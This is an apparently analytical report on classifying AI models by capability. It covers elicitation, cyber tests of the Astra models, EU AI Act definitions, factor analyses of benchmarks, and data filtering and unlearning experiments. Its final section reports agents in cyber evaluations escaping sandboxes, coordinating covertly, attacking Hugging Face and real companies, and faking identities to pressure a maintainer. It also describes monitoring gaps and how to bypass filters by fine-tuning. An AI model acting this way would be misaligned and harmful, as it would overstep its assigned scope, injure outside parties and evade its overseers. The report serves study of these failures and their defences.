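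The result depends on elicitation. Write e for one way of testing a model: the prompt, the tools, any extra training and the computing time. Let s(e) be the model's score under those conditions, and θ the score that marks the dangerous ability. The model has the ability if

s(e) ≥ θ for at least one e that a capable user could try.

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but the model may still have it after a hundred failed attempts, because testers try only some of the possibilities. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

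Chance makes this worse. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 5% of attempts. The probability that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so a test of 12 attempts would more often than not record no break-ins. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%, of getting in at least once.

Testers also sometimes leave out simple techniques. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ones, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a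 report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on that judgement alone.

### The Astra tests

OpenAI's two Astra models illustrate both kinds of evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this judgement on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The classification was made because OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this capability.

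On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published positive evidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack exercise on a simulated company network that had no planted way in. According to the abstract of the institute's full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had analysed the likely threats to the network and reviewed its security. The models had to find a route and use it without human help.

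EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures are decent evidence that it lacks the ability, but the Astra models' successes are stronger evidence that they have it, because someone might still find a better way to run Sol.

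The conditions limit what the successes prove. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the models a head start. On a strict reading, the models can take over an undefended network of this kind when given that head start. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber includes automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and the Astra models look well past that. A model can reach the Critical threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, which a test on a single simulated network cannot establish. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general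 goal. The test comes much closer to establishing this, which supports the caution OpenAI showed in August, but competent assessors could still disagree about whether one network without defenders counts as "hardened targets".

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured what the models can do (the set K) rather than what a member of the public can get from them. That is the right test for deciding how well OpenAI should guard the weights. A customer who wants to know what the product will do needs a second test with the safeguards on, much as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed different descriptions.

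A class is also of limited use until it is tied to a required action. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not having worked these out when it published the threshold.

### What can change after release

An assessment of a model's capabilities can go out of date even if its weights stay the same. Better prompts and more computing time raise the model's score. Tools can matter more than either, since access to a command line can let a model carry out an attack it could otherwise only describe. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat without human intervention, so whether a model meets the definition may depend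 on laboratory robots that a customer buys a year after the assessment.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It can add skill in a narrow field or remove the model's refusals, and anyone can do it to an open-weight model. OpenAI therefore says testers should fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights. The company also reopens its assessment when it offers fine-tuning, publishes weights or adds significant features. Google reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

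These rules bind the developer, who may never learn what customers have attached to the model. If the developer hosts the model, it can at least monitor the traffic. If customers download the weights, nobody is obliged to reclassify the model unless the law puts that duty on whoever modifies it.

### Trusted access

Developers can avoid part of the problem by classifying users. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the arguments that can justify a release, meaning the argument that the people who get the model will not use it for the harm in question. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security workers who verify their identity fuller use of its models' cyber abilities. Anthropic's membership list for Project Glasswing works on the same principle. In 2024, Anthropic planned to examine both a partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of its intended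 use when considering such exemptions.

A trusted-access programme reverses the approach of the Entity List, which restricts named parties, by blocking everyone from the sensitive functions except those it has approved. It suits penetration testing, where the customer's identity matters more than the commands used.

An identity check establishes who someone is, but a verified engineer can still attack a former employer or lose a password, so the provider has to keep monitoring users after granting them access. Independent researchers and small foreign firms also find it harder than banks do to prove they are legitimate, though they may be the ones who find a security flaw. The method is useless for open weights, because users can run the model without going through the provider.

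### Generality and purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider sells it. Because "significant" is open to interpretation, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a rule of thumb that a model belongs to the class if it was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold that only transcribes speech is still outside the class, because its range of tasks is narrow.

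A smaller group of models carries "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figures. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. Either side can therefore contest the compute-based classification with evidence about the model, which makes this a more careful use of compute as a proxy than entry 4E091. Publishing a model's weights does not remove it from this class, although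 it would have exempted the model under the American rule.

The guidelines also treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Hardly any customer will use that much compute, and removing the model's refusals takes far less.

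The Act classifies finished systems by purpose. An AI system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Certain purposes make a system high-risk, including screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and marking exams. Declaring a system to be "for coding and customer service" would have legal effect, because it would ordinarily keep the system out of the high-risk class.

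The Act also covers customers who use a system outside its declared purpose. Suppose a recruitment agency takes a general chatbot sold for drafting letters and uses it to rank applicants. This change of intended purpose makes the system high-risk, and the agency legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original maker must help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. The declared class therefore makes whoever introduces a new use responsible for it, but does not prevent the chatbot from ranking applicants.

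In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. Duties for uses such as hiring would apply from December 2027 at the latest instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 at the latest instead of August 2027. The proposal did not change the definitions of a general-purpose model or of intended purpose.

American presidential orders have relied less on purpose. President Biden's 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model covered models with dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing them. It therefore classified K, as the institute's test does with the safeguards off. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement, so a developer who disputes that a model belongs in it can formally stay out.

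### Capability, use or developer

Regulators could base their rules on any of these. The argument for using capability is that danger comes from what a model can do, and a government that waits for a harmful use will sometimes act too late. The main weakness of this approach is that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a given capability.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, it often lacks access to the information that would show whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They therefore want most defences placed where the harm would occur, such as in email filters. This approach fits fraud well but fits the Astra results less well, because a defender has to protect every route into a network while an attacker needs only one, and the owner of a small company's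 network may not know that attacks have become so cheap.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced models, identified by a feature of the business, such as very high annual spending on AI research and development. A company's spending is easier to audit than a model's abilities, and a spending threshold does not need to be reset each time training methods change. The rule would exempt start-ups and universities. It would also cover what happens before release, including weak security and the company's internal use of unreleased models.

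The developers' documents support this last point. OpenAI applies its framework to significant agents that it uses only internally, and Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models. Rules that apply when a model goes on sale would not cover these systems.

One reply is that a small company can build a dangerous model while staying far below any spending limit, by fine-tuning a strong open model or training a cheaper one on a larger model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover the company that published the original model, but only while it was still deciding whether to publish. A company that spends heavily may also have dozens of harmless models, so the regulator still needs a way to decide which ones to examine. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations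 and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Anthropic now recommends something close to the developer-based view. Outside bodies would decide which developers must analyse their risks, and then judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. Judging the cases would be harder than choosing the developers, because the outside bodies would have to decide for themselves whether a model like Opus 4.6 is below a threshold, using the same inconclusive tests that Anthropic had.

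## Experiments on whether a model's capabilities can be separated

A provider's safety classifiers are separate from the model, so anyone who obtains the weights can run it without them. A declared class would be much more reliable if developers could build a model that lacks the forbidden ability. In the notation used earlier, they would remove one class of tasks from K, the set of tasks the model can do, and leave the others intact. This works only if the ability is at least partly separate from the others inside the model. Researchers have looked for such separation by studying which test scores rise and fall together across many models, and by trying to remove one ability from a single model.

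### What factor analysis measures

Psychologists developed factor analysis because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The method looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the pattern. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation for one model's list of test scores, x:

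x = Lf + e.

Here f is the model's level on each factor, L is how strongly each test depends on each factor (the "loadings"), and e is whatever the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a badly worded question.

Suppose many models take four tests, two on programming and two on biology. Imagine first that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the scores move exactly together. In principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, the largest component of m tests that all correlate at r accounts for a share of the variation equal to

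(1 + (m − 1) × r) / m,

which here is (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.85. One overall score per model would capture 85% of the differences between models. Now suppose the two programming tests still correlate at 0.8, and so do the two biology tests, but a programming test and a biology test correlate at only 0.1. The largest component's share falls to 50%. A second component, which contrasts programming with biology, accounts for another 40%. In that world it would make sense to declare a model strong in one and weak in the other.

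### One large factor

Real scores look more like the first case. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did find three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), but their sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. One result still suggests some separation: models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at next-word prediction.

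Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started from four abilities in a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. A statistical model with these four abilities produced impossible values, so they chose one with a general factor and a smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge. The AI models' scores for law and ethics, for health, and for miscellaneous facts correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. A model's health score therefore almost determined its law score, which makes it hard to justify declaring the two separately.

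Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, extracted a general component and two smaller ones weighted towards reasoning and programming. Within a family of similar models, the general component rose with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. This agrees with BIS's view that compute is a reasonable proxy for capability when the design is fixed and a weaker one across designs.

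*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found the same dominance in newer data.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
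| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The first row is less of an exception than it looks, because Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads shared variation across several related factors. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single component would have explained at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or 58%, of the variation.

The general factor may be weakening. Krakauer divided the models by release date and compared their results on four tests. The largest component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when developers began selling models specialised in reasoning. The later group had only four models, so this is a hint at best. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which used another dataset, attributes almost 70%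 of the variation to one factor and finds up to three factors that are larger than chance would produce.

### Why scores that rise together prove little

A company could sell a chess program and a translation program that share no code as a single product, and double the budget for both every year. The growing budget would raise chess and translation scores together across the yearly editions, and a factor analysis would find one dominant factor. A customer could still delete the translator without making the chess program any worse.

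*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve performance on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

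In Epoch AI's own data, the largest component explained about half the variation, and the second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that ranked high on the second component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively weak at video and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the bottom five were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

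Much of the correlation between test scores may also come from the models' size and release date. Kearns argues that the general factor largely reflects model size. He fitted an alternative in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and left no dominant factor. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between tests that span long periods. Even so, Epoch AI found that tests in the same subject category were only somewhat more correlated than tests in different ones, with median correlations of 0.79 and 0.68.

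Factor analysis can also miss a separate ability. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, points out that an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the differences between them and so never appears as a factor. A sample of models that all fail to build working exploits would therefore show no exploit factor, and a regulator could infer nothing from this about the next model.

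### Ability scales for a single model

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) measures what questions demand instead of comparing models with each other. It introduces 18 scales. Most describe abilities or knowledge, such as logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences, and two describe how unusual and how long a task is. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

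In one method, researchers measure a model's knowledge of natural science by taking questions that mainly require it and plotting the model's success rate at each level of knowledge required. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, that level was 4.3. Adding hard questions lowers the model's average score but leaves its measured ability roughly unchanged.

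Researchers can then compare a question's demands with a model's profile. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For tasks new to the predictor, the ADeLe Team reports accuracy of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the model, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

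Across 15 models, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Reasoning and, more surprisingly, social understanding improved most in models trained to work through a problem step by step. Developers can therefore change knowledge somewhat independently of reasoning and social understanding, which a single general factor would hide.

These profiles are the closest thing in AI evaluation to a machine tool's datasheet. A developer can measure one before release, an outsider can repeat the test, and the result, unlike a world ranking, doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. But the scales measure general abilities, which don't match the dangers on developers' lists. One scale covers knowledge of mathematics, logic and computer science together, so a high score on it is equally consistent with being able to write payroll software and being able to hack into it.

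### How Mythos Preview's cyber skill arose

The clearest case of a dangerous ability emerging alongside useful ones is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they did not explicitly train it to find or exploit security flaws. They describe the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and add that the same improvements made the model much better at patching flaws.

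The ability to write exploits improved abruptly between Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws that the model had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more. In a second test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither Opus 4.6 nor the smaller Sonnet 4.6 ever did.

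Finding a security flaw and exploiting it are different abilities. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost always failed to exploit them. Epoch AI, which gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, found a major advance in exploitation after that. Basing a class on the gap between the two abilities would have been risky, because the gap closed in the next model without anyone aiming to close it.

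This is Anthropic's own account, and it describes one model, with no comparison model trained differently. A model "not explicitly trained" for exploitation could still have seen a great deal of writing about security in its training data. The account does fit the striking rise Anthropic reported on many benchmarks at once. For programming and exploitation, at least, this is evidence for the deep world, because a developer who wanted only a better programmer seems to have got a model that was also better at exploitation.

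### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The simplest way to keep a model from learning an ability is data filtering, in which the developer deletes documents on a chosen subject before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions.

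A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers and similar documents. The strong filter deleted every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a trained classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced deletions in that stage to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

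The researchers deliberately deleted too much in order to miss as little as possible. Anthropic made the same choice with the safety margin around Fable 5's classifiers, where a mistaken block annoys one user. Deleting a document by mistake instead removes something harmless that the model might have learned from it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless but stand in for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, while guessing would give a quarter. The filtered models did much worse, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

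O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology text related to the threat. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. They report that attackers can consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred steps or fewer. Resistance to such fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models.

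An attacker with money would find 300 million tokens a small obstacle. The original training used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the retraining takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about nine hours on one H100 chip working at 40% of its peak. The harder part is probably collecting enough suitable text and knowing what belongs in it. A hobbyist might give up at that point, but a state laboratory wouldn't.

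Filtering also did not stop the models from using the missing information when a user or a search tool put it in the prompt. A model can lack a fact and still have the reading and reasoning skills to apply it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this use of supplied information. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

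The models were also small. Training one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, 4,400 times fewer than the 10²⁶ in the American and Chinese list entries. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains, or learn them from the few documents a filter misses. Larger models learn more from rare documents, so a filtering error rate that is acceptable at one size may be too high at another.

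### Unlearning and removable parameters

Developers often discover a problem only after training, when starting again would be very expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. One such method, circuit breaking, is also meant to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless examples.

The usual weakness of attempts to remove an ability from a model is that the underlying knowledge remains. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, so a little more training can bring them back. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), which presents a newer unlearning method called LOCUS, notes that the method's first step, suppressing the main internal directions associated with an ability, does not rule out other pathways that could support it.

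LOCUS therefore adds a second round of training, and its arithmetic shows what makes an ability hard to remove. Write g for the change in the weights that would make the model forget. The method also finds the directions, Q, in which changes would harm ordinary skills. It then removes the part of g that lies in those directions:

g′ = (I − QQᵀ)g.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, and ordinary skills depend only on the first. If forgetting virology requires the change (3, 4), the method removes the 3 and applies (0, 4), which keeps four fifths of the change's original length. If forgetting how to write exploits requires (4.9, 1), the method applies only (0, 1), which keeps about a fifth. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. When a dangerous skill and a useful one rely on the same weights, an unlearning method can protect the useful skill only by leaving most of the dangerous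 one intact.

A third approach is to choose in advance which part of the network will hold the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an experiment on a model of 0.7 billion parameters. Whenever the training text contained one of 20 virology-related words or fragments, such as "virus", "vaccine" or "cell", the researchers steered the resulting learning into a small reserved part of the network. They then removed that part and measured the damage by loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher on a set of biology documents related to weapons and 0.032 higher on general educational text.

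The target was damaged between five and six times as much as everything else, but there was some damage elsewhere. Labelling 20 fragments was also enough to affect virology text in general. This is an advantage over filtering, because a filter has to recognise each document it should delete.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refines the idea by dividing the parameters into two groups, one to keep and one to discard. Training on dangerous examples cannot change the first group. During some of the training on ordinary examples, the developer sets the second group to zero so that the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets it to zero permanently.

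In principle, a developer could save both versions and get a restricted and an unrestricted product from one training run. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it used filters and kept the weights identical. If localisation worked well enough, someone who stole the restricted version would not get the missing knowledge. An inspector with access to the weights could confirm that the reserved parameters were zero, but only tests could show whether other parameters held some of the knowledge.

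### Virology and integer overflow

Both O'Brien and colleagues and the *Gradient Routing* team chose biology, which is a favourable subject for these experiments. Much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, that a model can hardly deduce from general principles. These findings appear in a limited number of documents with distinctive words. A filter can find most of those documents, and a model trained without them can still write a contract or debug a website.

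One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for decoding video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and records the slice number for each small block of the picture in a 16-bit field. It also uses the largest number that fits in this field, 65,535, to mean "no slice yet". Normal video has only a handful of slices per frame. But slices are numbered from zero, so if someone makes a frame with 65,536 of them, the last is number 65,535. The program then treats an empty neighbouring block as part of the same slice and writes outside its own memory. The flaw had been there for 16 years, despite heavy automated testing.

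To do this, a model needs to know how large a number 16 bits can hold, notice that the slice counter can exceed it, and follow the consequences through the code. None of this requires a forbidden fact. A programmer needs the same knowledge to write a video decoder that doesn't crash. A filter can't rely on vocabulary either, because words like "counter", "pointer" and "memory" occur throughout ordinary programming.

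Parts of the skill are more distinctive. Turning a flaw into a reliable attack on a modern browser involves specialised techniques with their own names and literature, and filtering out that literature might make a model slower or less reliable at such attacks. But a capable model might rediscover the techniques by trial and error, since it can run the program and see what happens. An experiment could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one without the security literature, and comparing them on both exploitation and ordinary repair work. Anthropic's account of where the skill came from gives some indirect evidence that filtering would not separate the two well.

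Some capabilities in biology are also hard to separate. Mythos-class models outdid specialised protein models at predicting changes to a virus's shell without being explicitly trained for that task. Reasoning about proteins is probably more like debugging than like remembering the results of an experiment. The useful distinction is therefore between facts that a model has to have read and results that it can work out, and both biology and computer security contain some of each.

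### Which classes the evidence supports

The best-supported class is narrow: models trained without a specified body of factual knowledge. A developer could declare, for example, "We removed documents on the listed virology topics. The model scored below a stated level on a named test, with no search tool, and still did so after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text." The developer can know that the first sentence is true before training and that the second is true before release. An outsider with access to the data and the weights can check both. The declaration doesn't cover what the model will do when a user gives it the missing documents, so the provider of a hosted model would also have to declare which sources the model can search.

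The evidence moderately supports a class based on overall capability. Because one factor accounts for much of the variation between models, it is easier to state roughly how capable a model is than to list what it can do. This favours coarse measures such as training compute or a combined benchmark score. These measures will work less well if models specialise more, as Krakauer's last four models may have begun to do. A combined score can also hide an unusual strength in the area that worries a regulator.

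There is little support for a class such as "writes software but cannot find security flaws". Declaring that a model is "for coding and customer service" has no better support if it is meant to describe what the model can do. For now, a developer who wants a model that programs well but lacks comparable skill at cyberattacks mostly has to choose between selling a weaker model and putting filters around a strong one. Anthropic combines the two by filtering requests to Fable 5 and passing the blocked ones to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

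## AI agents that acted outside their assigned tasks

A company that can't remove an ability from a model can still tell the model which job to do. Whether this works matters most for agents, which can run programs and send messages on their own. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their tasks and attacked outsiders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a similar disclosure by Meta. The two companies and the institute had all switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so these cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour, but better evidence of how far a stated task alone limits an agent.

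### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret piece of text, called the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only one specified vulnerability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. It could install software packages through an internal service.

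OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in the package service. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service and found login credentials exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents then joined an attack on the company, running code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

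The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because they had already worked out how to calculate the flags and OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had obtained them. The agents expected such a check and were looking for a way to fool the program at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to missing safeguards. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. The monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff also missed earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report says that on 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

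OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and now requires the monitors whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken.

### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in exercises from an outside partner, Irregular. Each agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The prompt stated that the agent was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look.

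- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
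- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real, though in most of Anthropic's later replays it kept attacking.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Nobody had properly checked that the connection was closed, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber tests have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each test. They must also confirm that the task is solvable and run a monitor that ends the test if the agent goes outside the test's scope.

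Every prompt must now state the permitted targets, actions and networks as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone misconfigures the network. A description such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assigned AI agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found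 no resulting real-world harm.

Chaos Labs' company blog post *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that AISI's prompt named the networks in and out of scope but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the public internet. AISI confirms that it gave no specific instruction against misusing the connection or deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

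AISI's general security monitoring eventually detected unusual outgoing traffic, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. The institute is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

### Did the models fail or the people?

Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that OpenAI's models had gone rogue, because this framing shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and isolated the test environment badly. In their view, the models followed instructions that "carried no boundaries that the operators had reliably enforced". Anthropic's July report similarly described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

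They are right about enforcement, but OpenAI's agents did have a stated boundary, and their reasoning often acknowledged it. One agent called the attack "outside intended scope", then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. A few declined, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access.

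By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation of its own cases. It now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and admits it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

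Anthropic also tested whether stating the scope helps. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A stated scope limits an agent, but the effect faded within a few turns, while the original runs took 10 to 34 hours. A boundary stated at the start might work better than one inserted mid-attack, and repeating it often would probably help too.

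OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A large operation could still have problems. If, for example, 5% of runs would otherwise go wrong, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.05%, or ten runs in 20,000, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

Training may explain part of the behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Newer models seem to misbehave less. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

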